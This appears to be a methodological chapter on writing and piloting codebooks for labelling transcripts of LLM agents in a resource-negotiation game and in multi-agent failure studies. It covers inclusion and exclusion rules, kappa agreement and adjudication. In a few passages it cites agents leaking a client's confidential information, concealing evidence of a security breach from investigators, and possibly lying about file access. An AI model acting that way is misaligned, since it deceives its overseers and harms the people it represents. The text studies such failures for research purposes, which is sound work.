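The researcher should settle the category definitions before the main coding begins. Suppose a coder halfway through the 2,880 negotiation rounds decides that a 5/5 split no longer counts as withdrawal. Withdrawal will then appear to decline in the second half, although the agents have not changed. If a definition does change later, coders must recode everything they coded under the old one. Cemri and colleagues revised their definitions on a small set of runs and settled them before building the full collection.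 Ideally, the main results would also exclude the transcripts that supplied the categories, because a pattern that prompted a category is bound to appear in the material where someone first noticed it.

### Failed runs and unfamiliar settings

Pitre and colleagues started from 7,300 debates, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and kept the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. This is a sensible way to study failure but, as they acknowledge, it leaves out what happens in successful debates. That affects which categories can emerge and how researchers interpret them. Someone who reads only failures will see agents agree early and then get the answer wrong, and may reasonably call this "premature consensus". The same early agreement might look like efficiency in a debate that ended in a correct answer. Researchers also cannot assume that an error found in a failed debate caused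 the failure, since 91.2% of the 500 successful debates that Pitre and colleagues later checked contained at least one error.

A set of categories built only on failures will also tend to lack names for things agents do well. Yao and colleagues drew their categories from all kinds of negotiation rounds, and the judge marked partition-setting in 43.9% of the rounds that reached the best joint result but in only 1.6% of overdrawn rounds. For repair, the figures were 29.5% and 0.9%. Someone who had read only the overdrawn rounds, of which there were about 450, would have seen roughly seven cases of partition-setting and four of repair, and could easily have missed both categories.

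Selecting runs by their outcome can also hide failures. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private information often acted for different people or organisations. In one run, a vendor's agent and a client's agent settled a dispute over a service outage for $24,000. The result passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage. A researcher who read only the failed runs would have missed this disclosure.

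The same study is a good test of whether categories carry over between settings. MAST's categories rest on the assumption that the agents are on the same side, so withholding a fact that another agent needs counts as a failure. In one run, for example, an agent in charge of a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format a username should have, and the logins kept failing. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that this assumption does not hold when agents represent different parties. A negotiator that conceals its client's lowest acceptable price is doing its job, and in the dispute over the outage the failure was disclosing information. But withholding information can still be a failure in these settings, as when an agent conceals evidence of a security breach from the people investigating it.

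Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore built a new set of 20 failure modes, again by reading transcripts and merging categories until no new ones appeared. They defined each failure in relation to the party that the agent represents. They also compared what agents said with records of what they had done, because an agent that falsely says "I have no access to that file" may be lying or mistaken, and coders can't tell which from the conversation alone. They used automated tagging for much of the work and acknowledge that it may have missed failures.

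The negotiation game lies between these settings. The two agents need each other to avoid an overdraw, but each has instructions to maximise its own reward, so an agent that keeps its projects private has not necessarily failed. Yao and colleagues' disclosure tag suits this game because it records when an agent reveals its projects and does not treat silence as an error. If they had used "information withholding" from MAST, they would have counted a legitimate bargaining tactic as a breakdown.

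## Writing inclusion and exclusion rules for withdrawal, repair and partition-setting

A name and a one-line definition leave most decisions to the coder. In the microscope example, agent A wanted six hours and booked two. From the short definition of withdrawal, a coder can't tell how much less than six hours an agent must book, or what counts as evidence that it gave way out of caution. Written rules settle these points in advance, so that coders can label a case the same way without consulting each other.

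### The parts of a codebook entry

The usual format for a category definition comes from teams that code interviews, which have to write down the limits that a researcher working alone could keep in mind. In 1998 Kathleen MacQueen and three colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposed an entry with six parts: a name, a brief definition, a full definition, inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria and examples. Richard Boyatzis recommended five parts that same year: a label, a definition, a description, "qualifications or exclusions", and examples.

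Roberts, Dowell and Nie (2019), in *Attempting rigour and replicability in thematic analysis of qualitative research data*, followed Boyatzis when they coded interviews with general practitioners and acupuncturists in New Zealand. The qualification for their code "feelings of inferiority" limits it to feelings between clinicians and excludes those between patients. The qualification for "fear of rejection" instead allows the fear to be about a patient or a practitioner, and to have a basis or not. Because qualifications can contain either limits or permissions, a coder who treats them all as exclusions will apply "fear of rejection" too rarely.

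Researchers still write definitions with include and exclude criteria. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, for interviews about chatbots and factory dashboards.

In the negotiation study, Yao and colleagues give each core label a name, a definition, inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria and an invented example. They also add a line on how the behaviour helps or harms grounding, and mark the label as positive (partition-setting and repair) or negative (withdrawal). That marking seems unwise in a document for coders, who might hesitate to use a "negative" label for a round that ended well. A more useful addition would be a near miss, meaning a round that looks like the behaviour but should not get the label.

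### The three rules in full

Yao and colleagues instruct the judge to apply "AND-logic" to the inclusion criteria and to be strict. For a category with inclusion criteria I₁ to Iₙ and exclusion criteria E₁ to Eₘ, the rule is:

label = I₁ AND I₂ AND … AND Iₙ AND NOT (E₁ OR E₂ OR … OR Eₘ)

One inclusion criterion that fails is enough to rule out the label, and so is one exclusion criterion that applies.

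The rules below come from the general rubric, which Gemini 3.1 Pro applied. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the final labels for withdrawal, repair and project disclosure using a separate specialist rubric, whose wording may differ.

A round counts as **withdrawal** only if all four of these conditions hold:

- An agent ends up with a markedly cautious result. It may claim too little, avoid valuable resources, take leftovers, buy little or nothing, or buy a bundle that completes no project.
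- Its reason is fear of conflict or an overdraw, an unpredictable partner, an earlier failure, or an ultimatum that pushed it away from its original plan.
- A more valuable plan appears to have been feasible.
- The purchase reflects a retreat from that plan, even if the agent tried to clarify or repair matters earlier in the round.

The label does not apply in any of these cases:

- The smaller claim is part of an explicit, feasible split that both agents agreed to and carried out.
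- The agent had no better option.
- The agents bargained their way to an explicit fallback plan, which is an adaptation and not a retreat.
- The round overdrew because an agent claimed too much or broke an agreement, and nobody retreated.
- An agent only sought clarification after a failure. If it tried to restore understanding and did not retreat, the coder should use repair.

With a short name for each condition, the rule becomes:

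withdrawal = cautious result AND fear AND better plan AND retreat AND NOT (agreement kept OR no better option OR negotiated fallback OR overdraw without retreat OR clarification without retreat)

**Partition-setting** also has four inclusion criteria:

- The agents converge on resources, projects, roles or areas that don't overlap.
- They share the division in one of two ways. Either both publicly accept it in the current round, or both explicitly continue a division that they set up and followed earlier.
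- Both acknowledge the division, accept it or visibly act on it, and their messages make clear that it isn't one agent's idea alone.
- Their purchases stay within the division and reduce competition for the shared supply.

Seven exclusions follow:

- One agent proposed a division, and the partner neither accepted it nor was already following it.
- The agents agreed on a one-off split of quantities that doesn't create separate areas.
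- The purchases merely happen not to overlap.
- The agents were bargaining over amounts of the same resource.
- One agent claimed an area, but the other did not acknowledge or respect the claim.
- The purchases overlap in a way that breaks the division.
- The agents cleared up a confusion and avoided a clash, but set up no durable roles or areas. This is a case for repair.

partition-setting = separate areas AND (accepted now OR continued from earlier) AND visibly shared AND purchases comply AND NOT (unaccepted proposal OR one-off split OR accidental non-overlap OR bargaining over one resource OR ignored claim OR broken division OR repair only)

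**Repair** has three inclusion criteria:

- At least one agent detects a misunderstanding, an uncertainty, a potential conflict or an earlier failure.
- An agent responds to the trouble by asking for clarification, sharing private facts that help, putting a wrong assumption right or suggesting a new plan.
- As a result, the agents share a better understanding of the situation or arrive at a new plan that both understand.

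The repair label does not apply to routine planning in which nothing has gone wrong or become unclear. If an agent notices a problem and withdraws instead of clarifying it, the coder should use withdrawal, not repair. The exclusion list also includes a permission to apply the label even when the result is not the best possible.

repair = trouble detected AND attempt to fix it AND (better understanding OR shared new plan) AND NOT (routine planning OR withdrawal instead of clarification)

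### What exclusion rules do

Some exclusion rules keep out behaviour that only resembles the category. If A buys only stone and B buys only wood, their purchases look like a partition, but the two agents may just have had different projects. Similarly, a warning that overdrawing voids the round is not a threat unless the agent uses it to apply pressure.

Other exclusions set a threshold of evidence. Agreement abandonment requires a public commitment "specific enough that the partner could plausibly rely on it". Two coders could easily read that phrase differently, so Yao and colleagues add examples of what does and doesn't qualify. An agent that says it is "leaning toward focusing on stone" has made a commitment, but one that says it "might take wood" has not.

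A third use of exclusion rules is to send a case to another category. If two agents hold incompatible beliefs but resolve the conflict within the round, the coder should use "repair" instead of "misaligned mental models". A purchase that breaks an explicit agreement is not by itself evidence of misaligned models, and the coder should consider "agreement abandonment". These rules determine which label takes precedence in particular pairs, although a round can still carry several labels.

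A pointer to another category can also leave the coder without a label. Suppose an agent asks for clarification after an overdraw, gets an evasive answer and sticks to its original plan. The withdrawal rules direct the coder to repair, because the agent tried to restore understanding and did not retreat. But repair requires the exchange to have achieved something, so that label doesn't apply either. A clearer wording would be "consider repair, and apply it only if its own criteria hold".

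Chen, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teammates for Conflict Support*, handle precedence by fixing the order of the coding steps. Their taxonomy describes how an AI system might help a team in conflict. The coder first chooses one dominant type of conflict, according to whether the dispute is mainly about the work, how it is organised or the relationship between people. The coder then records what triggered the conflict and the AI's strategy, stance and goals. "Rapport building" can be either a strategy or a stance, so the coder marks it as a strategy if reducing tension is the main action and as a stance if it only sets the tone of another action. For decision authority and the AI's role in the team, the coder marks "not specified" if there is no explicit evidence.

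A fixed order avoids circular cross-references, but the coder then has to judge what is dominant. It would also suit the negotiation game less well, because an agent there can clear up one misunderstanding and break a different promise in the same round. The "not specified" option would be easier to borrow. With a yes-or-no label for withdrawal, "the agent was not afraid" and "nothing reveals the agent's reason" get the same answer, and an analyst may want to separate them.

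Many exclusions in the negotiation codebook have no effect because the inclusion criteria already rule out the same cases. Withdrawal requires a better feasible plan, so an exclusion for agents with no better option can't change any label. It also requires a retreat, so the exclusions for overdraws and clarifications without a retreat can't change any label either. Only the exclusions for kept agreements and negotiated fallbacks can remove a round that meets all four inclusion criteria for withdrawal. For partition-setting, six of the seven exclusions repeat an inclusion criterion in negative form. The other requires "durable" roles after a repair, even though the inclusion criteria allow a division made in the current round.

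A codebook writer can test an exclusion by trying to describe a round that meets every inclusion criterion but is barred by the exclusion. If there is no such round, the exclusion is only a reminder of the inclusion criteria. Reminders can help coders avoid common mistakes, but they would be better placed in a separate list.

### The cost of many conditions

Every extra condition gives the coder another chance to be wrong. Suppose a coder judges each of withdrawal's four inclusion criteria correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance of judging all four correctly is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the five exclusions are separate judgements of the same difficulty, the chance of judging all nine correctly is 39%. To get all four inclusion criteria right 90% of the time, the coder would have to judge each one correctly 97.4% of the time.

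These errors make the coder more likely to miss a true withdrawal than to apply the label wrongly. A true case needs four correct "yes" answers, so the coder would miss about a third of true cases on the inclusion criteria alone. A round that fails one criterion gets the label only if the coder is wrong about that criterion and right about the other three, which happens about 7% of the time. If 100 of 300 rounds are true withdrawals and the other 200 each fail exactly one criterion, the coder would label about 66 of the true cases and 15 of the others. That is about 80 rounds in total, so the coder would report a prevalence of 27% instead of the true 33%.

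Rules that require many conditions at once therefore tend to make a behaviour look rarer than it is, and they also lower agreement between coders. Two coders with this error rate, working independently, would give the same answer for a true case only 55% of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A coder who wrongly believes that an agent was afraid will probably also see its purchase as a retreat. Clustered errors affect fewer rounds than the calculation suggests, so 66% is better treated as a reason for caution about length than as a forecast.

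The human check on the judge fits this pattern for withdrawal. In the 40 rounds that people also labelled, the human labels contained 17 withdrawals and Gemini's, under the general rubric, only 8. For repair, however, there were 6 human labels and 19 from Gemini. One possible reason is that repair's criteria allow four kinds of trouble, four kinds of response and two kinds of result, so 32 combinations satisfy the rule. An agent that is unsure what its partner wants, asks, and gets a useful answer has arguably met all three criteria, and only the exclusion for routine planning would prevent the exchange from being coded as repair. The number of conditions is therefore a poor measure of strictness unless one also considers how easy each is to meet. The judge may also have misapplied the rules.

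It would help to have coders record each criterion separately and let a program combine the answers. Yao and colleagues ask the judge for only true or false on each label. If two coders give different answers, the labels don't show whether they disagreed about the agent's fear or about whether a better plan existed. Separate answers would take longer to collect, but they would show which sentence of the codebook needs revising.

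### Borderline rounds

Rounds that are easy to code are a poor test of a rule. Careful coders could disagree about the cases below, some of which are invented and some taken from the published transcripts.

Suppose both agents bought too much stone in the previous round and overdrew the supply. B asks how much A needs, A says five, and B can see that the remaining five are enough for its own best project. B still buys a little gold for 2 points because it doesn't want to risk another void round. This is withdrawal, even though B sought clarification first. It also meets the printed criteria for repair, because B responded to a failure, asked a question and understood A better afterwards. The exclusion doesn't apply, since it covers only an agent that withdraws *instead of* clarifying, and B did both. However, the definition of repair requires the agents to produce a better-aligned plan, which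 they did not do. Deleting "improves shared understanding" from the criteria and requiring a revised plan that both agents accept would leave withdrawal as the only label.

Suppose A asks B to concentrate on wood while A takes the stone. B replies that it is still thinking, then buys only wood. A buys only stone. The result matches A's proposal, but B never accepted it, so this is not partition-setting. The answer could change if the pair had agreed on the same division in an earlier round and both explicitly continued it. But in half the games one agent lost its memory after each round, and an agent can't knowingly continue a division it doesn't remember. The codebook should state that these pairs have to accept a division again each round.

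Equal splits are easier to code when the purchases are known. In the published example of a fairness appeal, both agents proposed buying five units of silicon each for the sake of fairness, and each bought exactly five. This round gets the fairness tag. It does not count as partition-setting, because the agents divided one resource by quantity. It does not count as withdrawal either, even if a better plan existed, because they carried out an explicit agreement. If nothing had gone wrong beforehand, repair does not apply, and the round has no label for how the split came about.

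The withdrawal rule conflicts with itself when an agent accepts an ultimatum. In the published example of threatening language, A offered to buy six units of pixie dust if B committed itself to four, and threatened to buy all ten otherwise. B committed itself to four. The inclusion criteria cover a retreat forced by an ultimatum. But if both agents then bought what they had promised, they also carried out an explicit agreement, which rules the label out. A retreat forced by a successful ultimatum would therefore almost never count as withdrawal. Adding one sentence to the rule would fix this: "Consent given in response to a threat does not count as agreement."

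Broken agreements create another difficulty. In a round that Yao and colleagues print in full, A proposed taking six stone and two or three gold. B thought privately that five or six stone would be better for itself, but that A seemed set on six, so B accepted four and made its purchase. A then said it would take all ten stone and bought them, and the pair overdrew.

The researchers describe A's conduct as agreement abandonment, and it looks like a plain case. But the rules exclude an agent that "publicly revises its plan before finalization", and A announced the change in the message that accompanied its purchase. B had already bought by then and could not react. The exclusion should cover only revisions that reach the partner while it can still change its purchase.

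B's conduct is harder to label. B settled for less because it expected resistance, which may be withdrawal. The exclusion for kept agreements would have ruled out that label if A had kept its word, but A did not. The label for B's choice therefore depends on what A did afterwards. Changing "a split that both agents carry out" to "a split that the agent itself carries out" would remove this dependence.

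The same round shows that "a more valuable plan" is ambiguous. With six stone, B could have run its best project twice and earned 18 points instead of 9. A would then have had four stone and could have run its own stone project only once, for 9 points instead of 18. Counting only these projects, the pair would earn 27 either way, so the plan was better for B but not for the pair. The codebook has to specify whether "valuable" refers to the agent's own reward or the pair's total. For withdrawal, the agent's own reward seems the better choice, because the agent is the one who retreats.

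An attempted correction can also leave a misunderstanding unresolved. In the published example of misaligned mental models, A stated that "project_c" requires two stone, and B replied that its project_c needs five gold and not stone. Both could be right, because each agent has its own private projects under the same three names. B noticed the mismatch and tried to correct it, but neither agent worked out why their descriptions differed, so the label is misaligned mental models. The right label would have been repair if B had added that A's project_c might be a different project, and A had accepted this and adjusted its plan.

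### Two published examples that don't clearly fit their rules

Coders often learn more from an example than from its rule, so an example that conflicts with the rule can cause serious coding errors. Yao and colleagues illustrate withdrawal with the round in which A and B both wanted six stone and settled on five each. If both then bought five, they carried out an explicit, feasible split they had agreed to, which the first exclusion rules out as withdrawal. The exclusion for a negotiated fallback seems to apply too.

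The excerpt does not include the final purchases. The judge's comment that the compromise avoided an overdraw suggests that both agents kept to it, though an agent might have bought less than its share. The printed messages also contain no sign of fear. The judge calls the split "safe", but this describes the result rather than the agents' reason for choosing it. Their private reasoning might show why they chose it.

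There are two ways to make the rule and the example agree. The researchers could keep the exclusion and replace the example with a round in which an agent abandons a valuable project without any agreement. Or they could allow some agreed splits to count, with wording such as this:

*A split that the agents agree to and carry out is not withdrawal, even if another plan was worth more. Exception: use withdrawal if an agent's messages or private reasoning show that it accepted less in order to avoid a clash.*

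The second version seems better, because agents can give way out of caution and still present the result as an agreement. Under that version, a coder who read only the printed lines would not count the 5/5 round as withdrawal, but a coder who also read the agents' reasoning might.

The choice could affect many labels. Yao and colleagues found that the agents requested identical quantities of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. About 176 of those rounds (48.8%) had a suboptimal outcome, compared with 940 rounds labelled as withdrawal. Not all of the 176 followed an explicit agreement, but unequal splits can raise the same problem.

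The partition-setting example has the opposite defect, because it shows the outcome but not the agreement. A writes that it will focus on glass and probably take all ten units. B writes that it plans to take around five rubies and some sandstone, and asks whether five rubies for itself and one for A would work. The excerpt then moves to the purchases, where A buys ten units of glass and B buys six rubies.

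These purchases don't overlap, but neither agent explicitly accepts the other's claim in the printed lines. B doesn't mention glass, and its offer of one ruby to A suggests that it didn't consider rubies its alone to buy. B also changed its plan, buying the sixth ruby and no sandstone. A coder could reasonably apply the exclusion for purchases that merely happen not to overlap. But this was the fourth and last round, so the agents may have been continuing an earlier division. A may also have answered B's question in a message that the excerpt omits.

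The theory of grounding offers a case for the label. A fitting reply can show acceptance without an explicit "yes", and B's reply could be such a case: A claims the glass, and B responds by planning around other resources. The codebook is unclear on this point, because one criterion requires both agents to "publicly accept or confirm" the division while another lets them "visibly act on" it. The following wording would settle the matter:

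*An agent accepts a division if it says so, or if it replies to the partner's claim by announcing a plan that leaves the claimed resource alone. A purchase without such a message is not acceptance. Each agent must accept the other's area. If the division began in an earlier round, note the round in which both accepted it.*

Under this rule, B's message counts as acceptance of A's claim to the glass. The coder would still need A's reply about the rubies, or an earlier round in which both had agreed, before using the label. A stricter codebook that required an explicit "yes" every time would be easier to apply, but it would miss pairs that coordinate smoothly enough not to need one.

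### How exclusions accumulate

Voluntary project disclosure looks like the simplest of the eight labels, since the coder only has to notice when an agent reveals something about its projects. Yet it has the longest list of exclusions. The inclusion criteria require the agent to state concrete project information in public, without a direct request for it, in a form that could help its partner plan. Project information means what a run requires, earns or costs, or a constraint on which projects the agent can complete. Under the exclusions, a coder must not tag an agent that only does one of these things:

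- states what it intends to buy;
- expresses a preference for a project or resource;
- gives a planned purchase or a number of runs;
- mentions that some quantity "should let me run" a project;
- names a resource that a project needs, without a quantity;
- reveals the information in private reasoning;
- gives information that is already public;
- repeats its own earlier disclosure without adding anything;
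- answers a direct question.

A tenth item is a permission, under which a fresh disclosure may count when the projects have changed.

Several of the exclusions quote remarks about particular resources, such as moonstone, pixie dust and starlight, and read as if someone added them one by one after meeting a doubtful case. Each is sensible alone, but together they make some very fine distinctions. For example, "3 wood should let me run project_b" gets no tag, while a statement that project_b requires three wood does, although a partner would learn almost the same thing from either. If the tag is meant to measure how much agents tell each other, this distinction may remove cases that the researcher wants.

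The first five exclusions all enforce one requirement, so a positive test could replace them:

*Tag the message only if it states how much of a resource one run needs, what a run earns or costs, or a condition without which the agent cannot complete a project.*

The quoted remarks could follow as a short list of examples and near misses. The exclusions for private reasoning and direct questions repeat inclusion criteria and could be cut. Those for public information and repetition could be merged into one rule that the information must be new to the partner, which would also cover changed projects and partners whose memory was wiped. The entry would then have a positive test and require that the agent volunteer the information publicly and that the information be new.

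The codebook's length makes it harder to apply as written. Its eight labels come with 31 items under inclusion criteria and 40 under exclusion criteria. A coder who consulted all 71 for each of the 40 rounds in the human check would make 2,840 checks. In practice, coders will learn the rules and stop consulting them, and may then apply a simplified version from memory. Some of the items also can't be true or false. Agreement abandonment lists seven items that "must hold", but three of them are notes on what evidence may count.

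A long list of exclusions does not guarantee that a coder will apply a label sparingly. In the 40 rounds, the human labels included 20 cases of project disclosure, compared with 27 from Gemini under the general rubric and 29 from Opus under the specialist one. Precise wording is worth the effort where a wrong label would change a conclusion. For example, the rule on agreed splits affects how many withdrawals are counted, so it deserves several sentences and an example of a near miss. Whether "3 wood should let me run project_b" counts as disclosure matters much less, and one example could settle it.

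## Piloting the codebook and revising it after disagreement

Researchers test a draft codebook on a small sample before the main coding and use the disagreements between coders to find rules that need work. People who write a codebook have trouble seeing its gaps because they know what they meant. For example, whoever wrote "a more valuable plan" into the withdrawal rule knows whose reward the phrase refers to, but a second coder has only the wording.

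### The pilot cycle

Geisler and Swarts (2019), in *Achieving Reliability*, a chapter of their handbook on coding text and talk, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. Two coders label the same sample without seeing each other's labels.
2. The researchers tabulate which label one coder chose where the other chose something else.
3. They go back to the disputed passages and work out why the coders differed.
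4. They revise the codebook and try it on a new sample.

Two to four cycles of piloting and revision are normal. Someone who did not help develop the codebook then codes a final sample of at least 10% of the data, and the researchers report the agreement on that sample.

The samples should cover the main differences in the data. The negotiation study had 72 combinations of condition and model pairing, with ten games each. One game from each combination would make a final sample of 288 rounds, or 10% of all rounds. For an earlier pilot, 12 games could be enough, one per condition. Drawing whole games is better than drawing single rounds, because a coder who has just discussed round 2 of a game will carry that discussion into round 3.

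Geisler and Swarts allow about 15 minutes of training and warn against giving coders any guidance that the codebook doesn't contain. If a trainer explains that an agreed split isn't withdrawal and the codebook omits this, the pilot tests the trainer's explanation rather than the codebook. They also want the coding scheme to fit on one page, or two at most, which is probably too short for the negotiation codebook's 71 criteria.

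A table of the disagreements shows which category boundary to revise first. In one of Geisler and Swarts's exercises, two coders sort 99 passages into four categories and agree on 79, for a kappa of 0.42. In eight of the 20 disagreements, one coder chooses category O and the other chooses P. If a clearer boundary led both coders to choose O for those eight, kappa would rise to about 0.69, even if the other 12 disagreements remained.

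### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Two coders may disagree about whether a round of the negotiation game contains withdrawal because one of them misread a purchase of six stone as four. They should correct the label and leave the codebook unchanged, since adding a rule for every such slip would only make the codebook longer.

Coders may also disagree because one read the agent's private reasoning while the other read only the messages. The codebook needs to specify which records both must read. If they read the same records and still understand "more valuable" differently, the rule is unclear and needs another sentence. Finally, one coder may have chosen withdrawal and the other repair because the agent asked for clarification and then retreated anyway. The categories overlap in this case, so the codebook has to specify which label applies or allow both.

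To tell these causes apart, coders should note the message or purchase that decided each label, and the criterion it met, as they code. A coder asked to justify a label a week later may give a reason that played no part in the original decision.

Geisler and Swarts add that the unit may be the wrong size, or that a scheme may mix two questions. If the only choices are "yellow chick" and "brown goat", a brown chick fits neither. Withdrawal has a similar problem, because it combines what an agent bought with why. Coders could first record whether the agent ended up with a cautious result, and judge its reason only if it did.

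Coders sometimes disagree because a category is missing. In *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026), two coders labelled 92 pieces of reflective writing by science and engineering students. They often disagreed over whether a passage showed a "personal connection" or a "connection with others". Many of the disputed passages used "we", as when a student wrote that nobody in the group was majoring in physics and that they had struggled to start. Neither category fitted, so the researchers added one for group experience and narrowed the other two.

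The same coders then labelled 44 new responses. Kappa rose from 0.224 to 0.550 for the most basic level of "connection with others", but fell from 0.383 to 0.239 for the same level of a category about academic disciplines. Unlike the first sample, the new one also included students from a summer research programme, so the difference in material may partly explain both changes. Researchers should still recheck every category after a revision, including those they didn't mean to change.

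Webb and colleagues also found that keywords and contrasting statements were enough to repair categories about what a student mentioned, but categories about how deeply the student had thought needed full examples, each with an explanation of why the label applied. Withdrawal probably needs explained examples too, because an agent can retreat out of fear without using any particular word.

### From about 0.3 to about 0.7

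Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 397 failures of AI agents from published research and 1,196 from GitHub. Each failure received four labels: its source (the agent, outside conditions or both), the stage of work at which it arose, the capability involved, and one of 65 specific types. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous boundary cases and to coders interpreting the specific types, stages and capabilities inconsistently.

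They revised the codebook, the templates for extracting evidence and the rules for boundary cases, then froze them all before the main coding. One boundary rule assigns a failure to the stage where the defect entered, if the evidence shows it, and otherwise to the stage where the defect first became visible. An agent that plans to use the wrong tool has therefore failed at planning, even if nothing goes wrong until later. If it picks the right tool but sends it malformed instructions, the failure belongs to execution. Another rule counts an outage of an external service as an outside condition, and wrong instructions from the agent as the agent's failure.

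A second person later labelled a sample from each collection without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa between the two human coders was as follows:

| Label | GitHub (150 failures) | Published research (80 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

More than the rules changed after the pilot. The second coder had 14 years of experience in computer science and had trained on a separate set of failures. Li, Bahsoon and Chen don't report who coded the pilot, how many failures it covered or which of the four labels the 0.3 to 0.4 refers to. The later samples may also have been easier, because they came from the collections that the researchers had used to build and adjust the categories, although the second coder was new to them.

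The rules probably helped, since agreement was much higher on all four labels and the second coder worked blind. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise is due to the rules. To find out, the researchers could have given one new pair of coders the old codebook and another the revised one, and had both pairs label the same fresh failures.

They also applied the frozen categories to 69 failures from later publications, and 68 fitted an existing type. This is good evidence that the list of types is broad enough, but it does not test agreement, because two coders can each find a type for the same failure and choose different ones.

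### Why the old transcripts are a poor test

Suppose two coders label 100 rounds for withdrawal and agree on 70. Of the 30 disagreements, 12 concern agreed splits and the other 18 are each unusual in a different way. The coders write one rule about splits and a small clause for each of the other 18. When they recode the same 100 rounds, agreement could approach 100% because every disputed round now has a rule written to fit it.

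Now they code 100 new rounds of similar difficulty. The rule about splits again settles about 12 disagreements, because splits are common. The 18 clauses rarely apply, because the new rounds have different peculiarities. Agreement is therefore about 82%. The revision has raised agreement by about 12 percentage points, but the test on the old rounds suggested nearly 30.

Memory makes this worse. Geisler and Swarts warn that coders who reuse a sample gradually memorise the "correct" labels and stop following the codebook.

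Recoding only part of a sample can raise agreement even if the coders have learnt nothing. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* (Halpin, 2024) describes a procedure in which the same coders recode their data until agreement reaches a threshold, and may revisit only the excerpts that the revised codes affect. If coders recoded only the 30 disputed rounds and each chose yes or no by tossing a coin, they would agree on about half of them by chance, which would lift overall agreement from 70% to 85%. A second pass over the remaining disputes would lift it to about 92%, and a third to about 96%. Agreement cannot fall, because the coders never revisit the rounds on which they already agree.

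Halpin notes that Krippendorff would bring in a new second coder instead, which seems the better advice. In Halpin's procedure, the coders do double-code more data after reaching the threshold, and it would be more honest to report their agreement on that data.

Coders can quickly check whether a revised rule gives the intended result on the transcripts that prompted the revision. But the reported agreement figure should come from transcripts that played no part in the revision, just as the MAST annotators took five new runs for each round of refinement.

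### A category that annotators read differently

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems, mostly on web tasks. Three annotators practised on examples and then independently labelled every run, using four categories adapted from MAST. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to three or more coders. Kappa was 0.696 for violating a constraint of the task, 0.718 for leaving a runtime problem unresolved, and 0.688 for a mismatch between plan, action and outcome. For repeated or stalled progress it was only 0.374, with a 95% interval of 0.306 to 0.440.

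The same people coded the same runs in all four cases, so the problem is probably the category. Coders can easily see repetition, but they also have to decide when persistence becomes a failure, since it is sensible for an agent to reload a page once after an error. The category also merges two MAST failure modes, repeating steps and not recognising when to stop, and the annotators may have weighted them differently.

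Luan and colleagues therefore set out an explicit decision rule. The label applies only when an agent repeats the same or equivalent behaviour after the record shows that its current plan cannot succeed. It does not cover a first failure, one justified retry, a retry with new parameters or evidence, or a real refinement of the plan. Coders assign a problem to the runtime category if the agent leaves it unresolved without repeating itself.

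For example, suppose an agent is searching a shop's website. The label applies if the site reports that search is unavailable and the agent sends the same query three more times. It doesn't apply if the agent tries new keywords after an empty result. If the agent gives up at the first error, the coder should consider the runtime category.

The rule is much clearer than the bare name, but coders could still disagree about when the record has "established" that a plan cannot succeed. One error message may convince one coder, while another waits for three. Luan and colleagues don't report a second round of coding under the rule, and they leave independent re-annotation to future work. It is also unclear whether the annotators already had the rule, because Luan and colleagues list it among the annotation rules but present it in their analysis of agreement as a response to the low figure. If the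 annotators did have it, 0.374 is the agreement they reached using the rule. Until someone tests the rule on new runs, it is best to treat it as a promising proposal.

### Adjudication

An analysis usually needs one final label for each unit, so someone has to settle the disagreements, a step called adjudication. The coders may discuss each case, three coders may take a majority vote, or another person may decide.

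Luan and colleagues used a fourth annotator as an adjudicator, who reviewed the full record and the other three annotators' labels and could overrule any decision. The adjudicator added 123 category labels that none of the three had given, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress. That category has 288 labels in the final data, so the adjudicator alone supplied about 30% of them. The adjudicator also removed 69 labels, including 16 on which all three annotators had agreed.

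The adjudicator had more evidence than any single annotator and may have been right every time. But the published kappas don't measure how often another adjudicator would reach the same decisions. To measure that, a second adjudicator would have to review a sample of the runs independently.

Luan and colleagues excluded the final labels when they calculated agreement, which is the correct procedure. If two coders disagree on 10 of 40 rounds and then settle all 10 by discussion, their final labels will agree 100%, however vague the codebook. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) distinguishes between agreement, which coders reach by talking through their differences, and reliability, which requires them to apply the same code independently. Only reliability gives some idea of how well a new coder would apply the same rules.

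Coders can also settle a dispute for reasons unrelated to the transcript. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) gives examples from Halpin's own teams. In one study, coders gave way on one passage in return for support on another. In a second study, a medical illustrator often deferred to a more experienced researcher. Halpin suggests comparing codes anonymously before any discussion and appointing someone to argue against the dominant reading.

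Researchers should keep the original labels to calculate agreement and the final labels to calculate prevalence. They should also note the reason for each change to a label.

### Should coders have to agree?

Some qualitative researchers object to agreement statistics altogether. They argue that coding is a reading of the material, that a good reading depends on knowledge gained through long familiarity with the material, and that two people may read a passage differently without either being wrong.

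Suppose an agent in the negotiation game wanted six stone and accepts five. One reader sees caution, another sees a fair concession, and a third thinks the agent is trying to keep its partner cooperative for the next round. A rule that allows "withdrawal" only when an agent mentions risk would make the three readers agree, but it would also discard their different interpretations. McDonald and colleagues warn that pursuing reliability can make researchers less sensitive to nuance and can marginalise some perspectives. They consider agreement statistics unsuitable when developing the codes is itself part of the analysis, or when a researcher works alone or is embedded in the setting. In their sample of research on human–computer interaction and computer-supported cooperative work from 2016 to 2018, only about one in nine qualitative papers reported such a statistic.

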